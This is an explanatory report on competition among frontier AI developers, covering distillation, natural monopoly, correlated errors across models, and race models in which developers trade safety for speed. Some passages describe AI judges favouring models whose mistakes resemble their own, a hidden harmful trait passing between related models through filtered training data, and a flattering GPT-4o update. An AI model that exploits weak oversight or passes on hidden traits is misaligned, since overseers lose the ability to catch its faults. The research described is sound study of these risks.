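Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader's finished model without access to its weights or training data. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers used this method to make Alpaca for less than $600, by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

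Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers learned its confident style without much of its knowledge. Copying reasoning seems to work better. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter open model and trained it on worked solutions from R1, its own much larger reasoning model. The smaller model then solved 73 percent of problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning.

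Leading developers try to prevent distillation by banning it in their terms of service and hiding their models' full reasoning. They can also keep a model unreleased, which leaves outsiders nothing to copy. Distillation can therefore shorten a developer's lead in released models, but not the lead it gets from a better model that it uses only internally.

Followers also learn from published research and from people who change jobs. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic used it to overtake Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But developers have published much less since ChatGPT's success. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect the market to stay concentrated even if nobody can keep a method secret, because a few companies may control the infrastructure and skills needed to use it.

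The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability also falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that it halves every eight months. After *t* months, matching a model that cost F to train would then cost

F × 2^(−t/8)

At that rate, matching a $2 billion model would cost about $700 million after a year and $250 million after two. Goldstein and Salib say that a follower can match the best model cheaply after only six months, but it would still have to pay about $1.2 billion. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. But it came out 21 months after GPT-4, and the $5 million covers only the final training run. They reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again. Their reply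 holds for a company that wants an old level of capability, but one that wants to stay six months behind the leader has to keep paying for new models.

They also argue that a follower with much less compute can get close to the leader because each improvement takes so much more compute than the last. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss, a measure of prediction error, only about 12 percent higher. But customers apparently value that small difference, or the leaders couldn't charge so much more than their models cost to run.

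Technology giants can enter without recovering F from model sales. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving away its Llama models, and doing so helped it gain a following after a late start. Its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept the largest rival social networks from benefiting. Free models limit what other developers can charge for similar ones, but Meta can stop releasing them whenever they no longer suit its main business.

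### Tests of natural monopoly

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 paper by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk for the American research institute RAND, defines a natural monopoly in the usual way, as a market in which one firm can supply a uniform product to everyone at the lowest total cost. It then lists criteria for testing whether the market for pre-trained models is one. The table applies five of these criteria to the evidence so far.

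| Criterion | Points towards natural monopoly | Points against |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Developers pay for research and training once | Serving costs rise with use, and capacity runs out |
| Economies of scope | One model does many kinds of work | Small models do routine work more cheaply |
| Sunk costs | Nobody can resell a failed training run | Owners can rent out their chips, as xAI did |
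| Network effects | User data may improve later models | Users gain little from one another |
| Uniform product | Users rated the top models of 2024 almost equally | Customers prefer different models for different work |

The RAND study classes the cost of running models as less significant than the costs of compute, data and research, while Goldstein and Salib take the opposite view. Anthropic's 2026 accounts fit the study's classification better. But a natural monopoly needs more than high fixed costs, and the results for the study's criteria of network effects, product differences and social costs favour the sceptics. On social costs, a harmful monopoly should bring high prices, poor quality or slow innovation, but AI models have improved quickly while the price of a given quality has dropped.

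Korinek and Vipra have moved only slightly towards the sceptics' view. Their 2023 paper found that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". After a year in which new firms entered the market, they still saw a strong tendency towards concentration, and they said rising investment costs were pushing the market increasingly towards natural monopoly. But they now thought market growth might offset that push. An oligopoly of a few frontier developers, with cheaper models not far behind, fits the evidence better than a natural monopoly does.

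### AI research that speeds itself up

Korinek and Vipra describe one more force, an "intelligence feedback loop", which railways and social networks never had. A developer with a better internal model can use it for research, and so may build its next model faster than its rivals. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could let the leader keep extending its lead, unless progress becomes harder too quickly.

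A simple model makes that condition exact. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies AI's efficiency by 2^*r*. Progress then speeds up by itself only if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take about eight and a half and six months when *r* is 2, but 24 and 48 months when *r* is 0.5. Outsiders can't measure *r* well for frontier AI, because developers keep most of their research secret. Developers also need chips to test new ideas, so even with plenty of automated researchers they could still have to wait for experiments to finish.

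Faster research can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. If a follower has the same chips and methods and reaches each stage four months later, it also gets the same acceleration four months later, so it stays four months behind. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a four-month lead amounts to just under 5 points. If progress were three times as fast, the same lead would amount to about 14 points.

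The lead time itself grows only if the leader has some further advantage. The leader could use its profits to buy more chips than its rivals, or keep its best models private so that nobody else could distil them or use them for research. Both are plausible. Keeping models private would reduce the leader's sales, but only until it was far enough ahead to make up for the loss.

There is little sign so far that the loop has produced a lasting lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept taking the record from each other, and the best score has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024. If the loop were already strong, the same developer should hold first place for longer and progress should accelerate. The lag of open-weight models shows no clear trend either. It has grown slightly on Epoch AI's index but shrunk on the British government's cyber tests.

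All this evidence comes from models that outsiders could test. The feedback loop would run on internal models, so a developer could have gained several months on its rivals without any change in the public rankings. Alder's lead in the invented example was similar.

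## Experiments on failures that models share

Many products run on the same few base models. When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

### How a better shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions in normal times, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than whatever it replaces. The farming comparison leaves out this harm, since it suggests that monoculture does harm only when something unusual happens.

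An invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. One applicant is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. The firms choose in random order. If a firm uses its own interviewers, they rank the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. Both firms can instead buy the same algorithm, which ranks the excellent applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent.

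If both firms buy the algorithm, they see the same ranking and hire its top two, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 85 percent of the time. If both use interviewers, the firm that chooses first hires her 60 percent of the time. When it misses her, the other firm hires her 70 percent of the time. Its interviewers rank her first 60 percent of the time, and another 10 percent of the time they rank her second, behind the person the first firm has just hired. One of the two firms therefore hires her 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88 percent of the time. The interviewers are less accurate than the algorithm, but the second firm's separate judgement can make up for the first firm's mistake.

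When both firms use the algorithm, each has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring the excellent applicant. If only one firm went back to interviewers, its chance would fall to 40.5 percent. So both keep the algorithm, although each would have a 44 percent chance if both gave it up.

The loss is small, as it is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In one case with three applicants, the total value of the people hired fell by about 4 percent. Under one common statistical model of ranking, sharing an algorithm made no difference. If the algorithm were good enough to rank the excellent applicant first 90 percent of the time, the two firms would do better sharing it than using interviewers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there.

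### The arithmetic of failing together

Shared failures are more worrying when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If two systems each fail with probability *p* and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means one system's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, and a correlation of 1 means they always fail together. Suppose each system fails 10 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0, both fail in 1 percent of cases. If it is 0.5, both fail in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 percent of cases, so the second system also fails in more than half of the cases where the first one does.

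Adding more systems may not help much. If the errors of *n* systems all correlate at ρ, their average is only as reliable as this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors that different small models made when estimating unfamiliar quantities. At that level, thirty models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise the figure above about 1.7 (1 divided by the correlation). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work. Agreement among ten judges may be only slightly stronger evidence than agreement between two.

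### Shared developer, shared architecture and shared capability

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They did this for each pair of models, using the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

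Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Kim and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each factor adds to a pair's rate of matching errors. "High accuracy" means that both models are one standard deviation above the average, and its row is the sum of three of the regression's estimates.

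| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| The same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| High accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, two accurate models from different developers therefore made the same mistakes more often than two average models from the same developer. On Hugging Face, the three effects were similar in size. Architecture means the design of the neural network. Many Hugging Face models with the same architecture are probably also versions of the same base model, so the architecture row may partly measure the effect of sharing a base model.

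Some pairs of models were almost identical. A model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost no protection. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

The effect of accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because some answer keys are wrong, and good models that give the right answer then appear to share a mistake. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, the test behind the Helm results, contained errors. For a model that scores 85 percent, faulty questions could account for a fair share of the 15 percent marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

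Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, isolated capability in a different way. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Their measure of similarity builds on this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

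If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, the same as the correlation in the example above. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gave to every option.

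Similarity was higher in the more capable groups on both tests, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. The researchers didn't establish why, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists some likely reasons. Developers train on much of the same public text, sometimes distil or fine-tune from the same models, and check their work against the same benchmarks.

Newer studies also find that models from the same developer share errors only slightly more than models from different developers, if at all. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers on a mix of subjects. Errors correlated at 0.53 for models from the same developer and at 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. The study of small models' estimates found no clear difference.

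### What buying from several developers achieves

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm ranked the applicants with an AI model and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used the same model for the same kind of job, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. The figure rose only somewhat when the firms were restricted to one company's models, so most of the benefit came from using different models, even if the same company developed them.

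Using a more diverse set of models didn't always help, either. When each firm had one job to fill, firms made their best hires with the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Applicants who received offers also did better when every firm used the same model, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose among them.

Combining programs from different models clearly improves reliability, but far less than it would if the models failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems and groups of programs then voted on the output. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that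 independent failures would have produced. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by different people also often failed on the same inputs.

Voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Shared mistakes explain part of the vote's lower score, but the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

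Chen measured a more extreme kind of shared failure by giving 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, so choosing among their answers could not have produced a correct one. The correlations between pairs of models had implied a rate of only about 2 percent. With just 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, and a problem that every model fails is also likely to be one with a faulty answer key.

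The gap between 2 and 5 percent is possible because how often pairs of systems fail together doesn't determine how often a larger group does. Suppose three systems each fail 10 percent of the time and any two fail together in 1 percent of cases. All three might never fail together, or they might do so in as many as 1 percent of cases. A company that tests its suppliers two at a time could therefore badly misjudge how often all of them fail at once.

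Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model supervises another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Drexler's safety case relied on separately developed critics, and these results suggest that a critic from another developer would help less than he assumed. A developer would have to measure how much two models' mistakes overlap before trusting one to check the other.

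### Similar answers to open questions

Models also respond similarly to requests that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent. Two models from different companies used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

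In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request are bound to look similar on this measure. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the 0.8 similarity mark used in the original study. Actual pairs of responses passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. When they tested 15 newer models, 80 percent of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, but answers varied more when the prompt asked for variety.

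Neither study compared models with people, who might also think of rivers. Wenger and Kenett made that comparison in another 2025 study and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This is a good reason to worry about culture and the range of ideas people meet, but it is weak evidence about dangerous failures, because models that choose the same metaphor haven't made a mistake.

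### Hidden traits that pass between related models

Distillation can pass on faults that nobody can see in the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

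A harmful trait spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had it write number sequences and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of ordinary questions, while copies trained on a normal model's numbers did so less than 1 percent of the time.

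The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's output moves its parameters in the direction the other's have already moved, whatever the output is about. They proved this for a single, very small training step. If the starting parameters differ, training on the same numbers doesn't move the model towards the trait.

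This is the clearest experimental evidence that sharing a base model creates a risk separate from those of shared training text or similar capability. But the traits were simple and the training data artificial, and a real dataset would mix many sources. The trait also spreads only when somebody trains a model on a faulty model's output, so two products that merely run on the same base model don't pass it to each other. Unrelated models can still pick up visible faults by distillation, because they can learn any behaviour that appears in the examples.

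### From test errors to catastrophes

These experiments show that models often get the same question wrong, but none measured anything close to a catastrophe. Deployed systems rarely all receive the same question at the same moment. A weakness shared by fifty tutoring apps would usually cause scattered mistakes over months, which people could notice and correct. The failures would coincide only if something triggered them together, such as a faulty update, a sudden change in financial markets or a deliberate attack. Some attacks that work on one model also work on others, so an attacker might not need to find a separate weakness in each.

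Errors that many systems make at once do little damage if the systems can only give advice, or if people and ordinary software can stop them. Test scores don't measure what a system has permission to do. Loss of control could also require many copies of a model to act together, which is very different from many models independently picking the same wrong answer.

It is also impossible to infer how correlated models' rare, dangerous behaviour is from how correlated their exam mistakes are. A plausible but wrong reading of a legal question may have quite different causes from a hidden tendency to deceive people. The correlation for dangerous behaviour could be lower, because developers use different methods to train their models to refuse harmful requests, or higher, if the same flawed training method were standard across the industry. The experiments give good reason to doubt any safety plan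 that multiplies small failure rates as though the failures were independent, but they don't show how likely dangerous failures are to coincide.

### Outages and central repair

Dependence on a few suppliers is also a problem for *operational resilience*, an organisation's ability to keep its important services running when something breaks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of foundation models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, and warns that a single defect could cause losses for many insured companies at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not making claims at the same time. The report advises them to exclude losses from failures of AI model providers for now.

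Buying from several developers helps much more with outages than with mistakes in reasoning. If one company's servers stop working, another's may well keep running, however similar their models are. But developers may rent servers from the same cloud company. And if a large developer failed, its customers would all turn to its rivals at once, and Anthropic says it already can't meet demand.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a fault that is harder to notice than an outage. A bank's credit model might keep scoring every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse, because the bank's customers have changed or the supplier has altered the underlying model. Software that checks only whether the model responds would not detect this. Shelby recommends that firms decide in advance how much error counts as a failure and keep a tested alternative ready.

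Central suppliers can, however, repair a fault for everyone at once. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it in April 2025, and ChatGPT's users didn't have to do anything. The case also shows the danger of central supply, because OpenAI's tests had missed the problem and a single update had spread it to a huge number of people.

A rough way to compare the two arrangements is to multiply the number of faulty products by the days each stays faulty. If 1,000 products run on one company's model and the company fixes a flaw in three days, the total is 3,000 product-days. If the products were instead spread evenly over ten developers who took an average of 30 days, the total would be 30,000 if all ten models had the flaw and 3,000 if only one did. The case for central repair is therefore strongest when separate models would have shared the flaw anyway,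 and the experiments suggest that they often would.

Quick repair is little use if most of the harm comes in the first hour. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and people had to fix them by hand. Central repair also works only if somebody has noticed the fault and knows how to remove it, which may not be true of a hidden trait.

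It also works only while the supplier controls the model. In the invented example, 700 products run on Cedar's free model. Cedar could publish corrected weights within a day, but each product would keep the flaw until its maker installed them.

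## Game-theory models of how rivalry affects safety

When fifty products share a base model, all fifty depend on how carefully its developer tested it. Testing takes time and computing power, and a developer with a rival close behind may decide it can't spare either. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

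These models can show when a race among many developers would be more dangerous than a race between two, and why. They can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because the people who build them choose most of the numbers.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first true AI, which it assumes would be extremely powerful.

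| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
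| ∆ | The gap in capability between the best team and the second-best |

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

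Suppose two teams, Alder and Birch, know each other's capabilities. Alder's is 0.9, Birch's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and Birch can win with any safety level below 0.4. Birch would expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from winning, compared with 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 if Alder wins. Birch would therefore choose a level just below 0.4, so Alder has to lower its own safety level to stay ahead. Once Alder reaches 0.6, Birch could win only with a safety level below 0.3, and would expect less than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets if Alder wins. Alder therefore wins at a safety level of 0.6, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

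In general, Birch expects *s* − ∆ from overtaking Alder and (1 − e)*s* from losing, where *s* is Alder's safety level. The two are equal when

s = ∆/e

If Birch's capability were 0.8, the gap would be only 0.1, Alder's safety level would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent. With a gap of 0.5 or more, Alder could choose complete safety without falling behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability. Weaker teams then take fewer precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, Alder would choose a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, however close Birch was. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway,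 and then the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/n.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. In this table, k stands for en − e + 1, and safety levels can't go above 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster when µ is small | Chance of disaster when µ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
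| Only their own | c/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), if µ < k | (k/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) |
| Everybody's | ∆/e | 1 − µ/((n + 1)e), if µ < e | 1 − µ/((n + 1)e) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)eµⁿ) |

### When an extra team adds danger

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | µ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
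| Everybody's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 4 | 12% | 17% | 27% |

If teams know everybody's capability, an extra team always raises the risk, because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If they know nobody's, extra teams raise the risk only once en is greater than µ.

The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Disaster then requires a weak winner, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. By the formulas, a third team lowers the risk if µ is above about 2.7 when enmity is 0.5, or above about 5.1 when enmity is 1. Adding still more teams can raise the risk again, as the rise from 3.1 to 4.0 percent shows. If enmity is below one-seventh, the formula has a third team lowering the risk at any µ, although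 Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams certainly make things worse when µ is low.

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and µ at 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 0 to 50 percent if teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and from 0 to 67 percent in the other two cases. A higher µ also makes the race safer, but technology largely determines µ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reducing enmity by building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

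The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. The paper describes this as close to the situation in 2013, when researchers didn't know which approaches would work. The assumption fits 2026 poorly, because developers can now compare their models on public benchmarks and use scaling laws to plan the next ones.

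### Luck and what rivals know

In this race the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a two-player version:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The parameter *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives a 65 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2, and almost certain victory when *m* is 20. A lower *m* leaves more to luck, which usually makes the race safer because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

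Luck also changes how information affects safety. Players compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may drop most of their precautions if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plotted, knowing each other's capabilities became more dangerous than not knowing at an *m* of about 6.

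Races may become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily to build a bomb first. Scaling laws may have had a similar effect on AI, though a developer with better methods can still beat one with a larger training budget.

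Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a developer can cause an accident before losing the race. Each player then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of its own but controls only part of the risk. If players don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and both players' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level a quarter lower than when only the winner's precautions matter, unless complete safety is still worthwhile for it.

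### How safety research can backfire

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safety research can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states can each deploy a powerful version of a technology, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. Making the powerful version safer can lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have been more careful, an effect known as *risk compensation*.

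A simplified, invented example shows how safety research can raise the risk of disaster. A developer's payoff is 0 if it wins, −0.3 if its rival wins and −1 if there is a disaster. The weaker version of its AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the developer wins half the time. Its expected payoff is −0.05 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about −0.19. With the powerful version, the developer always wins unless the AI causes a disaster. If the chance of that is 25 percent, the expected payoff is −0.25, so the developer chooses the weaker version. If safety research cuts the chance to 15 percent, the developer switches to the powerful version, and the risk of disaster rises from 5 to 15 percent. The research lowers the risk only if it gets the powerful version's chance of disaster below 5 percent.

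If losing is worse, at −0.6, the weaker version is worth only about −0.34. The developer would have used the powerful version even at a 25 percent risk, so the same research cuts the actual risk from 25 to 15 percent. In their fuller model, Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Trager, Emery-Xu, Stafford and others studied the same trade-off between safety and performance in another model. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without planning for how developers will use it.

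Risk compensation doesn't always cancel the whole benefit of more safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. When three companies in the model were forced to raise the share for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raised the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still fell from 75 to about 54 percent.

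### The number of rivals in models from 2026

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In equilibrium, a company stops speeding up when the danger removed by one more month of delay, measured across the industry, equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that the winner takes as a prize. With more companies, each one bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The expression equals 5.0 percent a month for two companies, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

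| | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| One speed limit for all, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ to make three companies race at the assumed speed, so the percentages are not forecasts. Gan also assumed that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each new company instead adds danger of its own, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five companies.

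In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divided a fixed pool of resources among the companies, and found that with more companies, more of the pool went to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. With fewer companies, giving each more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on precautions.

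Competition can also slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that companies may hold back to learn from a rival's experience, but that a rush to deploy is more likely when their technologies are alike. Leading models make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that their technologies are alike.

Most of these models therefore support the view that fewer developers are safer, but their agreement isn't strong independent evidence. Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all assume a large reward for being first. Many other models, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), include only two players, so they can't show the effect of adding a third.

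### Why the size of the lead may matter more

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know each other's capabilities, s = ∆/e, doesn't include the number of teams. The number affects safety only because ∆, the gap between the two most capable teams, tends to shrink as teams join. With n teams, the gap averages µ/(n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five.

The risk in a particular race can differ a lot from the average. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead of nine rivals chooses a safety level of 0.8, which gives a 20 percent chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a race between two teams that are 0.05 apart has a 90 percent chance of disaster. A developer with a comfortable lead can take time for testing and still finish first, but one that is barely ahead would lose its place if it did the same.

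The AI frontier in September 2026 looked more like the close race. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were at the front, about as few leading rivals as possible without a monopoly, but neither could count on a long lead. A merger between two developers a year behind would have reduced the number of competitors without giving either leader more time.

A large gap between developers can be unsafe if the one behind responds by taking risks. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard with little chance of winning tends to hold back, but a capable, hostile laggard may gamble, in which case the race becomes safer if that laggard catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports some evidence that people gamble when they are behind. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose unsafe development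 more often. However, unsafe choices in the game endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if they were also endangering everyone else.

*The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the reward for being first is high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

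A lead makes it easier for a company to be careful, but the company may not want to use its lead that way at all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra capability is worth nothing to a team that is already certain to win, so the team uses the whole surplus for safety. A real company could instead use the time to win customers or start on its next model.

### Races without a finish line

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends with the first AI. So far, the race between frontier developers has continued after each new model, and OpenAI has repeatedly regained the lead after losing it. Falling behind therefore hurts a developer less than it does in the model, so developers have less reason to skimp on safety. But a company that uses up a two-month lead on testing has to build another lead before it can do the same again.

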